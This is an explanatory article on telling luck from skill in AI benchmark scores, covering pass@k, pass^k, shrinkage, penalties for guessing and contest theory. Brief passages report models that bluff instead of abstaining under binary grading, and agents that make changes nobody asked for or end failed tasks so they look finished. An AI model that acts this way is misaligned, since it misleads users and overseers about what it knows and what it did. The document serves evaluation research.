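# Telling Luck from Skill in AI Evaluation Scores: Null Models, Bootstraps and Risk Adjustment

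## How luck gets into an evaluation score

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Testers put a *policy* through the tasks and publish its average grade as the score. A policy is a model plus the prompt, tools and settings that determine how it chooses its answers and actions. One complete pass through the benchmark is a *run*. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same policy can produce different scores, and a different set of tasks would also have produced a different score. Every published score therefore reflects both ability and luck. Investors long ago faced the same problem in judging fund managers, and many of the methods for dealing with it come from finance.

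Luck matters most when policies differ in how much risk they take. One policy gives safe answers that earn a middling grade nearly every time, while another tries ambitious solutions that sometimes earn full marks and sometimes fail. If the two are equally able, can a benchmark still rank the riskier one higher?

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks written by working engineers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to be reliable with only 100 tasks. Opus's grades on a given task varied more across the five runs, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their average) of 13.6 points, against 7.3 for Astra. Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Opus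 for 9. A leaderboard would therefore put Opus first if it counted any success in five tries, but Astra first if it required success every time.

The exact form of this case is a *mean-preserving spread*, a change that makes results more variable without changing their average. Opus and Astra only approximate it, since Opus may really be a few points better. The effect is larger lower down the table. Claude Fable 5.1, the least consistent model within a task, averaged 46.5% overall but 66.7% when only its best run on each task was counted. Counting only best runs raised Astra's score less, from 63.7% to 71.4%, so the gap between the two models shrank from about 17 points to about 5 without either model getting any better.

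### Task luck, run luck and chosen variance

Three different things go by the name of noise here, and they call for different remedies.

Task luck comes from the choice of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, so the score is an estimate of ability on the whole population. In its 2026 notice *New Report*, NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the fixed list of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population *generalized accuracy*. Task luck affects only generalized accuracy, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know. It exists even for a model whose answers involve no randomness. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025), one such model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and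 another gets 52. A fresh draw of 100 questions would typically move each count by about five, so the two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

Run luck is the variation in a score when the same policy attempts the same tasks again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a standard set of programming tasks and found that a score from a single run moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Many papers report improvements of two or three points. Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, includes a task on which the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

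Most of this averages out over a long list of tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while total scores varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds. An agent with a stable total can therefore still have a very unstable policy. Fable 5.1 is again the example, with the most stable total of the seven agents that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested.

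Whether task luck or run luck is larger depends on the comparison. Vrdoljak and colleagues put the 95% margin from task luck at 3.3 to 5.5 points and the margin from run luck at 0.4 to 1.9. Sida Wang, using data from many benchmarks, found that run luck usually exceeds task luck. These findings are compatible because Wang studied the difference between two models on the same questions, while Vrdoljak and colleagues gave margins for individual models' scores, averaged over five runs to reduce run luck. When two models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, so much of the task luck cancels, but the run luck does not because it is separate for each model. Less task luck cancels when different tasks are hard for each model, as is often the case with Opus and Astra. Comparing them task by task narrows the margin on their difference only from about 7 points to about 5.5.

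Chosen variance is the spread that a policy takes on through its own decisions, such as bold guesses, concentrated bets and long-shot strategies. It reaches the score as extra task luck or run luck, so readers confuse it with them, but a designer can increase or reduce it. Forecasting contests show it most clearly. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 events that each have a true probability of 0.5, with a penalty equal to the squared error of each forecast. A perfect forecaster answers 0.5 every time and always gets exactly 25 penalty points. A second contestant answers 0.4 or 0.6 at random. This contestant knows less and has a worse expected total, 26, but that total has a standard deviation of about 1 and beats the perfect forecaster's about 15% of the time. With answers of 0.3 or 0.7, the expected penalty rises to 29, and the contestant needs luck of more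 than two standard deviations to win. More questions also make a lucky win less likely. For forecasts that are off by 0.1, MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts the chance of beating a perfect forecaster at 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

There is a formula for how much variance a forecaster takes on. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores AI forecasters by how far they improve on the price in a prediction market. Let *b* be the market's probability, *p* the forecaster's, *q* the true chance, and *X* the outcome, 1 or 0. The improvement on one question is

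δ = (b − X)² − (p − X)² = (b² − p²) − 2X(b − p).

Only *X* is random, and its variance is q(1 − q), so

Var(δ) = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

The standard deviation of a forecaster's score grows in proportion to the forecaster's disagreement with the market. An agent that repeats the market price has a score with no variance, but that score carries no information about its skill. This complicates penalizing policies for variance, because a forecaster who knows better than the market can only show it by disagreeing.

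Contestants can also choose how much variance to take on according to their standing. MacKay was leading a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games left, and switched to much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to protect his lead. Contestants in second or third place have an incentive to submit bolder probabilities than they calculated. Whether an evaluation rewards this behaviour depends on the shape of its scoring rule.

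### Fund managers and the tools they prompted

Investors face the same problem when they choose a fund. If 4,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about four would beat it ten years running, and all four would look skilled. One check is whether winners keep winning. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues took the 1,010 US stock funds that finished in the top half in 2021 and found that 7.92% stayed there in each of the next four years. Coin flips would give 6.25%. For funds that hold large companies the figure was 4.49%, which they take as evidence of luck. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because pure luck should give a figure near 6.25%, not below it. Over a shorter period the same kind of fund did far better than chance, as 49% of 2023's top half stayed there in both of the next two years, against an expected 25%. Results probably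 fall both above and below chance because funds share investment styles, which do well for a while and then stop. So a streak can come from skill, from luck, or from holding whatever happened to be rising.

The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between the score and the average testers would get if they could repeat the measurement forever. For an average over *n* independent tasks, it is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √n. If a policy passes half of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

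A *null model*, or no-skill model, describes the scores that would appear if a stated kind of skill were absent. The *p-value* is the chance that this model produces a result at least as good as the real one. It is not the chance that the real result was luck, which also depends on how common skill is. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) built a simple null model for Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. Midway through, two of the language models had more than doubled their money. Ross simulated a trader who bought and sold at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades, and found that about 10% of the simulations matched the best model's profit. That is a p-value of about 0.10 for one random trader, but the best of several random traders would reach the same profit more often. By the end of the contest, all but two of the language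 models had lost money.

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a statistic would vary by resampling the observed data with replacement. To compare Opus with Astra, Vrdoljak and colleagues drew 2,000 new sets of tasks from their original 100, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and recomputed the gap each time. The middle 95% of the gaps ran from −1.4 to +9.7 points. A *permutation test* shuffles labels that would be interchangeable if there were no difference in skill. If Opus and Astra were equally able, which one got the higher grade on a given task would be arbitrary. The analysts therefore flipped the sign of each task's grade difference at random, repeated this 20,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.20.

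In finance, an *exposure* is a source of return that anyone could have without skill, such as owning shares while the market rises, and *alpha* is the average return left after subtracting the return from known exposures. In an AI evaluation, extra attempts at a task are an exposure. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) tested six language models as traders in replays of the US stock market and found no statistically significant alpha in any of 91 runs. But a year of returns is so noisy that a single run would have needed an alpha of around 14% to be detectable. Changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by an average of 5.2 points, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models in the 2026 market.

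The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above a safe or baseline return, divided by the standard deviation of that excess. Suppose two funds each beat the safe rate by an average of 4 points a year, with standard deviations of 8 and 16 points. Their ratios are 0.5 and 0.25, so the steadier fund has the higher ratio even though both earned the same average return.

### How much of a spread in scores is skill

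Suppose many policies take the same benchmark. Each observed score is the policy's true ability plus luck. If the luck averages zero and is independent of ability, the variances add:

Var(observed) = Var(skill) + Var(luck).

The left side of the equation comes from the leaderboard. The luck term is the square of a typical standard error, and subtracting it from the left side gives the skill term. Cochrane does this for mutual funds in *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, using simulations from Fama and French (2010), *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. Across funds, alphas divided by their standard errors had a standard deviation of 1.32. If no fund had any skill, it would have been 1.18. Since 1.32² ≈ 0.60² + 1.18², skill had a standard deviation of about 0.60 and accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance.

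If a leaderboard's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and a typical standard error of 5, the observed variance is 36 and the luck variance is 25, which leaves 11 for skill. The true abilities therefore have a standard deviation of √11, about 3.3 points, and skill makes up 11/36, or 31%, of the observed variance.

On average, only 31% of a policy's distance from the mean reflects ability, so the best guess at its ability is only 31% as far from the mean as its score. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. If the mean is 50 and a policy scores 62, the estimate is 50 + 0.31 × 12, or about 53.7.

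On real leaderboards, luck can account for a larger or smaller share of the variance than in this example. The seven models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* have scores with a standard deviation of about 15 points and standard errors of about 2, so by the same arithmetic about 98% of the variance is skill and shrinkage hardly matters. However, the bottom three models are within 1.3 points of one another, a narrower spread than we would expect from luck alone, so their order is not evidence of a difference in skill.

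When every policy faces the same tasks, an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together and does not spread them out. If the standard error includes this shared luck, the subtraction overstates the luck term and understates skill. The subtraction also assumes that luck averages zero, which is false under a rule that counts the best of five runs. That rule raises a variable policy's score every time testers repeat the evaluation, so the formula counts the increase as skill.

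Where luck does average zero, the right amount of shrinkage depends on the standard error of the policy's score. If the skill variance is still 11 and the mean is still 50, two policies that both score 62 can get different estimates. A steady policy with a standard error of 3 keeps 11/(11 + 9), or 55%, of its 12-point lead over the mean, for an estimate of 56.6. A policy that takes more chances and has a standard error of 8 keeps 11/(11 + 64), or about 15%, for an estimate of 51.8.

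## Checking whether a scoring rule pays for variance

The shrinkage formula assumes that luck averages zero, so anyone who uses it first needs to know whether the scoring rule turns spread into extra points. They can check this without data by applying a mean-preserving spread to a hypothetical set of results and comparing the expected score before and after. The rule rewards variance if the expected score rises, penalizes it if the expected score falls, and is neutral if the expected score stays the same.

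Suppose one policy earns 60 points out of 100 every time and a riskier one earns 50 or 70 with equal chance. A rule that reports the points themselves gives both an average of 60. A rule that squared the points would give the steady policy 3,600 and the risky one an average of 3,700. Squaring is *convex*, meaning that its graph bends upward, so going from 60 to 70 gains more than going from 60 to 50 loses. *Jensen's inequality* is the general result. For any convex rule f and any random result X,

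E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]),

where E means the average. The inequality reverses for a *concave* rule, whose graph bends downward. If the rule is smooth and the spread is small, the gain is about ½ f″ × Var(X), where f″ measures how sharply the graph bends at the average.

Many evaluations combine several results into one score. Averaging the results neither rewards nor penalizes variance. Keeping only the highest rewards it and keeping only the lowest penalizes it, because more spread raises the highest result and lowers the lowest.

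This check is safer to do on paper than on a real model. A tester could try to add variance by raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, but that may also change the average. When Bjarnason and colleagues raised the temperature of the coding model DeepSWE from 0 to 1, the share of tasks it solved rose from 20.4% to 31.4%.

### One try, several tries and the best run

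Agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. Agent B solves each task with a chance of 0.6, independently on every attempt. *Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks, and it is 60% for both agents. A solves 60 tasks on every run, while B's total averages 60 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9 tasks, so B's total is a mean-preserving spread of A's. A leaderboard that reports mean pass@1 neither rewards nor penalizes this extra variance.

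A single run cannot tell them apart either. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of a score into task luck and run luck. For one attempt at each of M tasks,

Var(score) = (τ² + σ²) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the success chances across tasks and σ² is the average variance within a task. Agent A has τ² = 0.24 and σ² = 0, and agent B has the reverse. The sums are equal, so on a fresh set of 100 tasks each agent's score has the same standard error of 4.9 points. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks show which agent is which.

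If the developer runs the benchmark ten times and publishes the best run, A still gets 60%, but B gets about 67.5% on average, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The distortion is worse when readers don't know about the other nine runs, a problem covered in "Correcting for repeated tries and for picking the winner".

If an agent solves a task with probability p on one attempt, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, p^k. Agent B has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and a pass^5 of 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Agent A has 60% on both. Pass@k raises B's score much more than publishing the best run does, because it picks the best attempt separately for each task.

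| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Effect of B's extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pass@1 | 60% | 60% | None |
| Best of ten runs | 60% | about 67.5% | Raises the score |
| Pass@5 | 60% | 99% | Raises the score |
| Pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% | Lowers the score |

Testers usually estimate these quantities from more than k attempts. The standard estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. If an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero because no group of five contains only successes.

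*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows how strongly pass@k favours occasional success. Let G(τ) be the share of tasks that a policy solves with a chance of at least τ. Then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ G(τ) · k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ,

a weighted average over levels of reliability. At k = 1 every level counts equally. At k = 5, two-thirds of the weight falls on levels below 0.2, and at k = 20 nearly 99% does. With enough attempts, pass@k just counts the tasks that a policy has any chance of solving.

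Real models can come close to agents A and B. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts each at 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as refunding an order or changing a booking. GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had almost the same pass@1. But Astra solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and 147 on none, while Kimi-K3 solved only 68 every time and failed only 31 every time. Their ranks, and those of three other models, depend heavily on the rule:

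| Model | Pass@1 (rank) | Pass@20 (rank) | Pass^20 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% (1) | 79.1% (9) | 47.5% (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% (2) | 91.1% (2) | 30.6% (3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% (5) | 71.0% (11) | 46.9% (2) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% (6) | 93.9% (1) | 17.6% (6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% (7) | 89.4% (3) | 10.9% (9) |

The pass^20 figures are somewhat generous because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed pass rate to the twentieth power, so a task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.36 of a success. Across all 18 models, the pass@1 order has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the pass^20 order and 0.83 with the pass@20 order. The weakest models come last under every rule, which raises both correlations.

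The ranking can change less when models get fewer attempts. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models three attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the highest pass@3, at 82.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%, compared with 67.8% for Sonnet and 57.8% for Gemini. A separate experiment made software tools fail at random. Pass@3 barely changed, while pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points, so a leaderboard that reported only pass@3 would not have shown most of the harm.

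In these studies, rescoring the same attempts under different rules changed the order of the models. None of the studies tests whether leaderboards favour variance-taking. Testing that would mean checking whether erratic models rank higher on public leaderboards than steady models with the same pass@1, or whether developers make their models more erratic once a leaderboard starts to count retries.

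### Pass marks, medals and compounded wealth

A pass mark can either pay for variance or charge for it, depending on where the mark lies. Suppose results follow a bell curve and the mark is 2. An able entrant with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has to land one standard deviation above its average, which happens 16% of the time. A weaker entrant with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 needs only two-thirds of a standard deviation, and passes 25% of the time. If the mark is −1 instead, the able entrant passes 98% of the time and the weaker one 63%. In general,

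P(pass) = 1 − Φ((mark − mean) / standard deviation),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. More spread helps an entrant whose average is below the mark and hurts one whose average is above it.

If the pass mark is 65 tasks, agent B does better than A, because B passes on about 18% of runs and A never passes. If the mark is 55, A does better, because it always passes and B passes about 87% of the time. Medals with fixed cut-offs are several pass marks added together. With one point for reaching 55, a second for 65 and a third for 70, A always earns one point and B averages about 1.07. That puts B slightly ahead, but moving the cut-offs could easily reverse the order. Medals for the top finishers work differently, because the cut-off depends on the other entrants (see "When only the top places count").

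In the results from Ye and colleagues, a pass mark favoured spread. They count an attempt as passed if its grade is above 0.75. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super averaged 56.2% on tasks that involved a conversation with a user, but passed only 13.2% of them in at least one of three attempts. On general office tasks it averaged only 41.7% but passed 34.8%. Its grades on the office tasks must have been much more spread out, with more of them above 0.75. Most of that spread probably comes from differences between tasks, not from luck. The choice of mark mattered less for the leading models. Moving it anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 left the pass^3 ranking nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89.

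All-or-nothing grading sets the pass mark at the maximum score, so no agent's average can be above it. *SaaS-Bench* breaks each task into checkpoints and counts the task as solved only if the agent passes them all. An agent that passes each of 12 checkpoints with an independent chance of 0.95 completes 0.95¹², or 54%, of its tasks. Suppose another agent also passes 95% of checkpoints on average, but does so by passing all of them on 95% of tasks and none on the rest. It completes 95% of its tasks. The number of checkpoints passed varies more from task to task for the second agent, and the rule rewards it for that. Under this rule GPT-5.4 tied for first place on the benchmark, although it came fourth on the average share of checkpoints passed. This difference in rank is weak evidence, since the best agents completed only about four of 106 tasks.

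Trading contests usually rank entrants by final wealth, which compounds. Suppose one trader gains 10% every period, while another gains 50% or loses 30% with equal chance, which also averages 10%. After ten periods, both have an expected wealth of 2.59 times their starting money. But the second trader's median result is only 1.28 times, because a 50% gain and a 30% loss together leave a gain of 5%. Rare, very large wins raise the second trader's average above the median. Ten good periods in a row, for example, would multiply the money by 58.

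Expected final wealth therefore neither rewards nor penalizes variance here, while a rule that scores the logarithm of wealth penalizes it because the logarithm is concave. Expected final wealth is neutral because the periods are independent. If the second trader made one bet that decided all ten periods, expected wealth would be about 29 times the starting money, and scoring by final wealth would greatly reward risk.

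### Credit for guessing

Accuracy with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing more directly, because a guess raises the average score as well as the spread. Suppose the 100 tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options, and agent A answers "I don't know" to the 40 it cannot solve, scoring 60. If it guessed blindly on those 40, it would get about ten right and score about 70 without knowing anything more.

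Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never a model's best reply under *binary* grading, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that tuning models to such tests teaches them to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

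The classical remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. With m options, a blind guess is right with chance 1/m. If a wrong answer costs c points, the guess is worth on average

1/m − c(m − 1)/m,

which is zero when c = 1/(m − 1). With four options the penalty is a third of a point. Agent A's 40 guesses then become an exact mean-preserving spread. Its expected score stays at 60, and its standard deviation rises from zero to about 3.7. It still has about a 42% chance of finishing above 60, so a lucky guesser can beat an honest abstainer even under a neutral rule. A model that can rule out one of the four options still gains a ninth of a point per guess on average, which seems fair because it does know something.

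Kalai and colleagues generalise the penalty to t/(1 − t), where t is a *confidence target*. An answer with chance p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. Setting t = 1/m gives the classical penalty. A target of 50% deducts one point per error, and a target of 90% deducts nine. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of two points, but the formula gives three.) They want benchmarks to state the target in the question itself. If the target is secret, models cannot adapt to it, and whether a bold or a cautious model scores better depends on the penalty.

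Penalties have already changed some rankings. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions and told them it was better to abstain than to be wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, with 39% right. But GPT-5 answered wrongly, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and came first with a score of 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have placed fourth.

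Later models show the same split. Early in 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 56%, in the tables of Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 55% accuracy but scored 33 after the penalty, while the older model scored 16. Subtracting each score from the accuracy shows that the newer model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and the older one 40%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

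Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer questions that have no right answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answers to two in every five questions on a reading test and counted how often models answered those questions anyway. Two Gemini models differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy but by 42 points in how often they did this. Adding an explicit "none" option cut these false answers for every model, but made ten of the eleven models more likely to abstain when there was a right answer.

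Graders also have to decide what counts as abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should not act. It usually gives no credit to an agent that stops without telling the user why, which it calls an "implicit abstainer". Giving such agents full credit raised Kimi K2.5's score by 24 points, and the new ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) scored open models under stated penalties. At a 75% target, two ways of scoring OLMo 3 differed by 0.31 points per question, and the rule for recognising an abstention accounted for 0.27 of that.

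The incentive to guess is even stronger when developers also train on the benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where any reply without the right number earns zero reward in training. But fixed penalties for errors can make models abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) found that models trained with one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for an error often learned to abstain on every question. Models trained with binary rewards became more accurate and stopped abstaining altogether.

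### When a rule should pay for variance

Agent B has a real ability that A lacks. With five tries and a reliable way to recognise a correct solution, B completes about 99 of the 100 tasks, while A still completes 60. Formal mathematical proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, so a failed attempt only uses computing time. Here pass@5 measures what the user gets, and treating B's extra 39 points as luck would be a mistake.

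Code with good tests comes close to this. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE, running in the software it was trained with, solved 34.4% of programming tasks on one try and 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% matters to programmers only if they can run adequate tests themselves. The benchmark's own tests decided which attempts succeeded, and someone fixing a new bug may not have a test that good.

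Many failed attempts at office tasks would look finished to someone who could not inspect the final database. Li and colleagues looked at almost 80,000 failed attempts, and in 67% of them the agent had changed some record, ended normally and received no error message from its last tool call.

The effect on B is easy to work out. Suppose that a check accepts every correct attempt and also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If B retries until the check accepts something, the chance that the accepted attempt is correct is

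p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.6, this is 69% when f = 0.67 and 97% when f = 0.05. Retries under the weak check therefore add about 9 points to B's 60%, whereas pass@5 would add 39. The formula assumes that a wrong attempt is no more likely to pass the check after earlier ones have failed. A model that keeps making the same convincing mistake would gain less.

Retries also take time and money. Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries can be undesirable on long tasks even when the agent eventually succeeds. Five tries cost roughly five times as much as one, so a fair comparison gives A the same budget, perhaps to spend on longer reasoning. Retries also make sense only if failed attempts are harmless. Li and colleagues' sandbox restores the database before every attempt, but a real hotel's booking system does not, and in 43% of the failed attempts the agent had made a change that nobody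 asked for.

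## When only the top places count

Retries and pass marks reward variance through the way they turn results into a score. A contest can reward variance even when its scoring does not, because only the top places win anything. A leaderboard that reports average grades doesn't favour high or low variance, but most readers look only at the first few names. An entrant's success then depends on finishing above the others, and with many rivals the chance of doing so is a steeply convex function of the score.

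In a hypothetical contest with ten entrants, nine are each equally likely to score anything between 0 and 100. The tenth can take a guaranteed 50 or toss a coin for 0 or 100, which also averages 50. The guaranteed 50 beats all nine rivals 0.2% of the time (0.5⁹), while the coin toss takes first place half the time. If everyone except the entrant in last place gets a prize, the guaranteed 50 earns one 99.8% of the time and the coin toss still only half the time. Against a single rival, either choice wins half the time.

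Spread also matters when nobody chooses it. In the pass-mark example, the able entrant's scores had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the weaker entrant's had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The difference between their scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16, so the weaker entrant wins 38% of the time when the two compete alone. If ten of each compete, we again expect the best of each ten to score about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, which is about 4.6 for the weaker entrants and 2.5 for the able ones. One of the weaker entrants comes first in about seven contests out of eight.

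Repeating the test helps less than one might hope. Averaging nine independent runs for each entrant divides both standard deviations by three, so the weaker entrant wins only 17% of one-on-one comparisons. But with ten weak and ten able entrants, the expected top score in each group is about 1.5.

### Why crowded contests encourage gambling

Economists have studied contests in which contestants choose their own spread. Hvide and Kristiansen (2003) let each contestant choose one of two fixed strategies or mix them, and found an example in which a larger field lowered the expected ability of the winner. Fang and Noe (2018) point out in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that this result depends on the particular strategies, and their own model lets contestants choose any gamble.

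Each contestant in this model is either strong or weak and knows its own type but not the others'. Ability fixes a contestant's average performance, but the contestant can freely choose any spread around that average, as long as performance never falls below zero. The best performers fill a fixed number of places, and contestants care only about getting one.

In the main example there are eight contestants, each equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong ones average 2 and weak ones average 1. If there is only one winning place and weak contestants always score below strong ones, a weak contestant can win only when all seven rivals are weak too, and its overall chance is about 0.1%. If it instead copies a strong contestant's strategy half the time and scores zero the other half, it still averages 1 but wins about 12% of the time, so weak contestants gamble. Once everyone has adjusted, a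 strong contestant has a 1/6 chance of winning and a weak one has a 1/12 chance. The winner is strong 66.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% if the organiser could pick on merit.

Let θ be the chance that a contestant is strong and *r* the ratio of a strong contestant's average to a weak one's. When the weak contestants gamble in this way, the chance that a winner is strong is

θr / (θr + 1 − θ).

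The number of contestants does not appear in the formula. Once a field is crowded enough that weak contestants gamble, adding more contestants of the same quality does not improve the winner, and adding less promising ones makes the winner worse on average. The contest is also poor at selecting strong contestants when abilities are close. If half the field is strong but only 10% better than the rest, the winner is strong 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

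More places can help, but only if there are enough of them to stop the gambling:

| Places among eight | Strong winners, chosen on merit | Strong winners in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3.82 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

With up to five places, two-thirds of the winners are strong. With six, a weak contestant wins about 51% of the time if it doesn't challenge the strong ones and 50% if it does, so it stops challenging them and the ranking follows ability again. The drawback is that about two of the six winners are weak. Fang and Noe score a selection by adding one for each strong winner and subtracting one for each weak one, and six places score best in this contest. Four would be best if the organiser could pick on merit. Fang and Noe also show that a cap on scores, or a lottery among a larger group of approved contestants, can reduce the gambling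 without making selection worse (see "Designing and auditing a scoring rule").

The contest model makes the strong assumption that developers can widen the spread of their scores without lowering the average. Making an AI model more erratic will often make it worse on average too, which would discourage some gambling. The contest model also leaves out effort. In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026), contestants can work to improve their performance as well as choose their risk. For a broad class of cost functions, more unequal prizes then lead to riskier output with a higher average. That might suit an organiser who wants one brilliant result, but it is bad for someone trying to find out which entrant is most able.

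### Evidence from the laboratory and from funds

People do respond to prizes in roughly this way. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, had 336 students at Wuhan University build their own gambles. Each student spread 100 markers over the scores from 0 to 50, with an average score of at most 9, and a computer drew one score from that distribution. In groups of four with a single large prize, the students' gambles had an average standard deviation of 9.2. When everyone but the last received the same prize, the average was 3.8. The theory predicted 10.2 and 3.4.

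Adding rivals had a similar effect. With the same prizes for winning and losing, the standard deviation rose from 6.2 in two-person contests to 9.2 in four-person contests with one winner. Tripling both the number of winners and the number of contestants made no significant difference, although the theory predicted a modest increase. Because the students could not raise their average above 9, the experiment isolates risk-taking well but provides little evidence about how much risk people take when they could also try to improve.

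Fund managers compete in a similar contest, because investors put most new money into the highest-ranked funds. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that managers whose funds lagged at mid-year then took more risk. A small improvement in rank gains little for a fund that is far behind, but a lucky bet might put it near the top.

Later studies suggest that the size of this effect depends on what managers stand to win or lose. Kim (2019), cited by Fang and colleagues, found that new money became less concentrated on top-ranked funds between 2000 and 2008, and that funds took less risk over the same period. Other things also changed in those years, so this is only suggestive. Kempf and co-authors (2009) found that managers who fear losing their jobs take less risk. In the contest model of Fang and colleagues, penalizing only last place reduces risk-taking, but extending the penalty to more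 low places increases it again, because escaping the penalty then requires a higher rank.

### How accurate forecasters lose tournaments

In Aldous's simulated forecasting tournament, the best forecasters lose even though nobody gambles on purpose. The 300 contestants state probabilities for 100 events whose true probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.95. The most accurate contestant always states the true probability, the least accurate is off by about 0.3 on every question, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. Each error is randomly too high or too low.

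In a one-on-one contest, the more accurate contestant usually wins. A contestant whose errors are 0.05 beats one whose errors are 0.10 about 77% of the time and one whose errors are 0.15 about 92% of the time. But in the full tournament of 300, the winner is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won in the simulation.

The reason is that the most accurate contestants make almost the same forecasts and get almost the same score, as if they were a single entrant. Less accurate contestants differ from one another, and a few of them make errors that happen to point towards what actually occurs. A short calculation shows why the winner comes from around 100th place. Suppose all the true probabilities are 0.5. A contestant who is off by σ on each of 100 questions has an expected penalty 100σ² higher than a perfect forecaster's, with a standard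 deviation of 10σ. With luck of *k* standard deviations, this contestant beats the perfect forecaster by

10kσ − 100σ²,

which is largest when σ = k/20. Luck of two standard deviations is therefore worth most to a contestant with errors of 0.1, who is the 100th most accurate in this field. Larger errors bring more luck, but the expected cost grows with their square.

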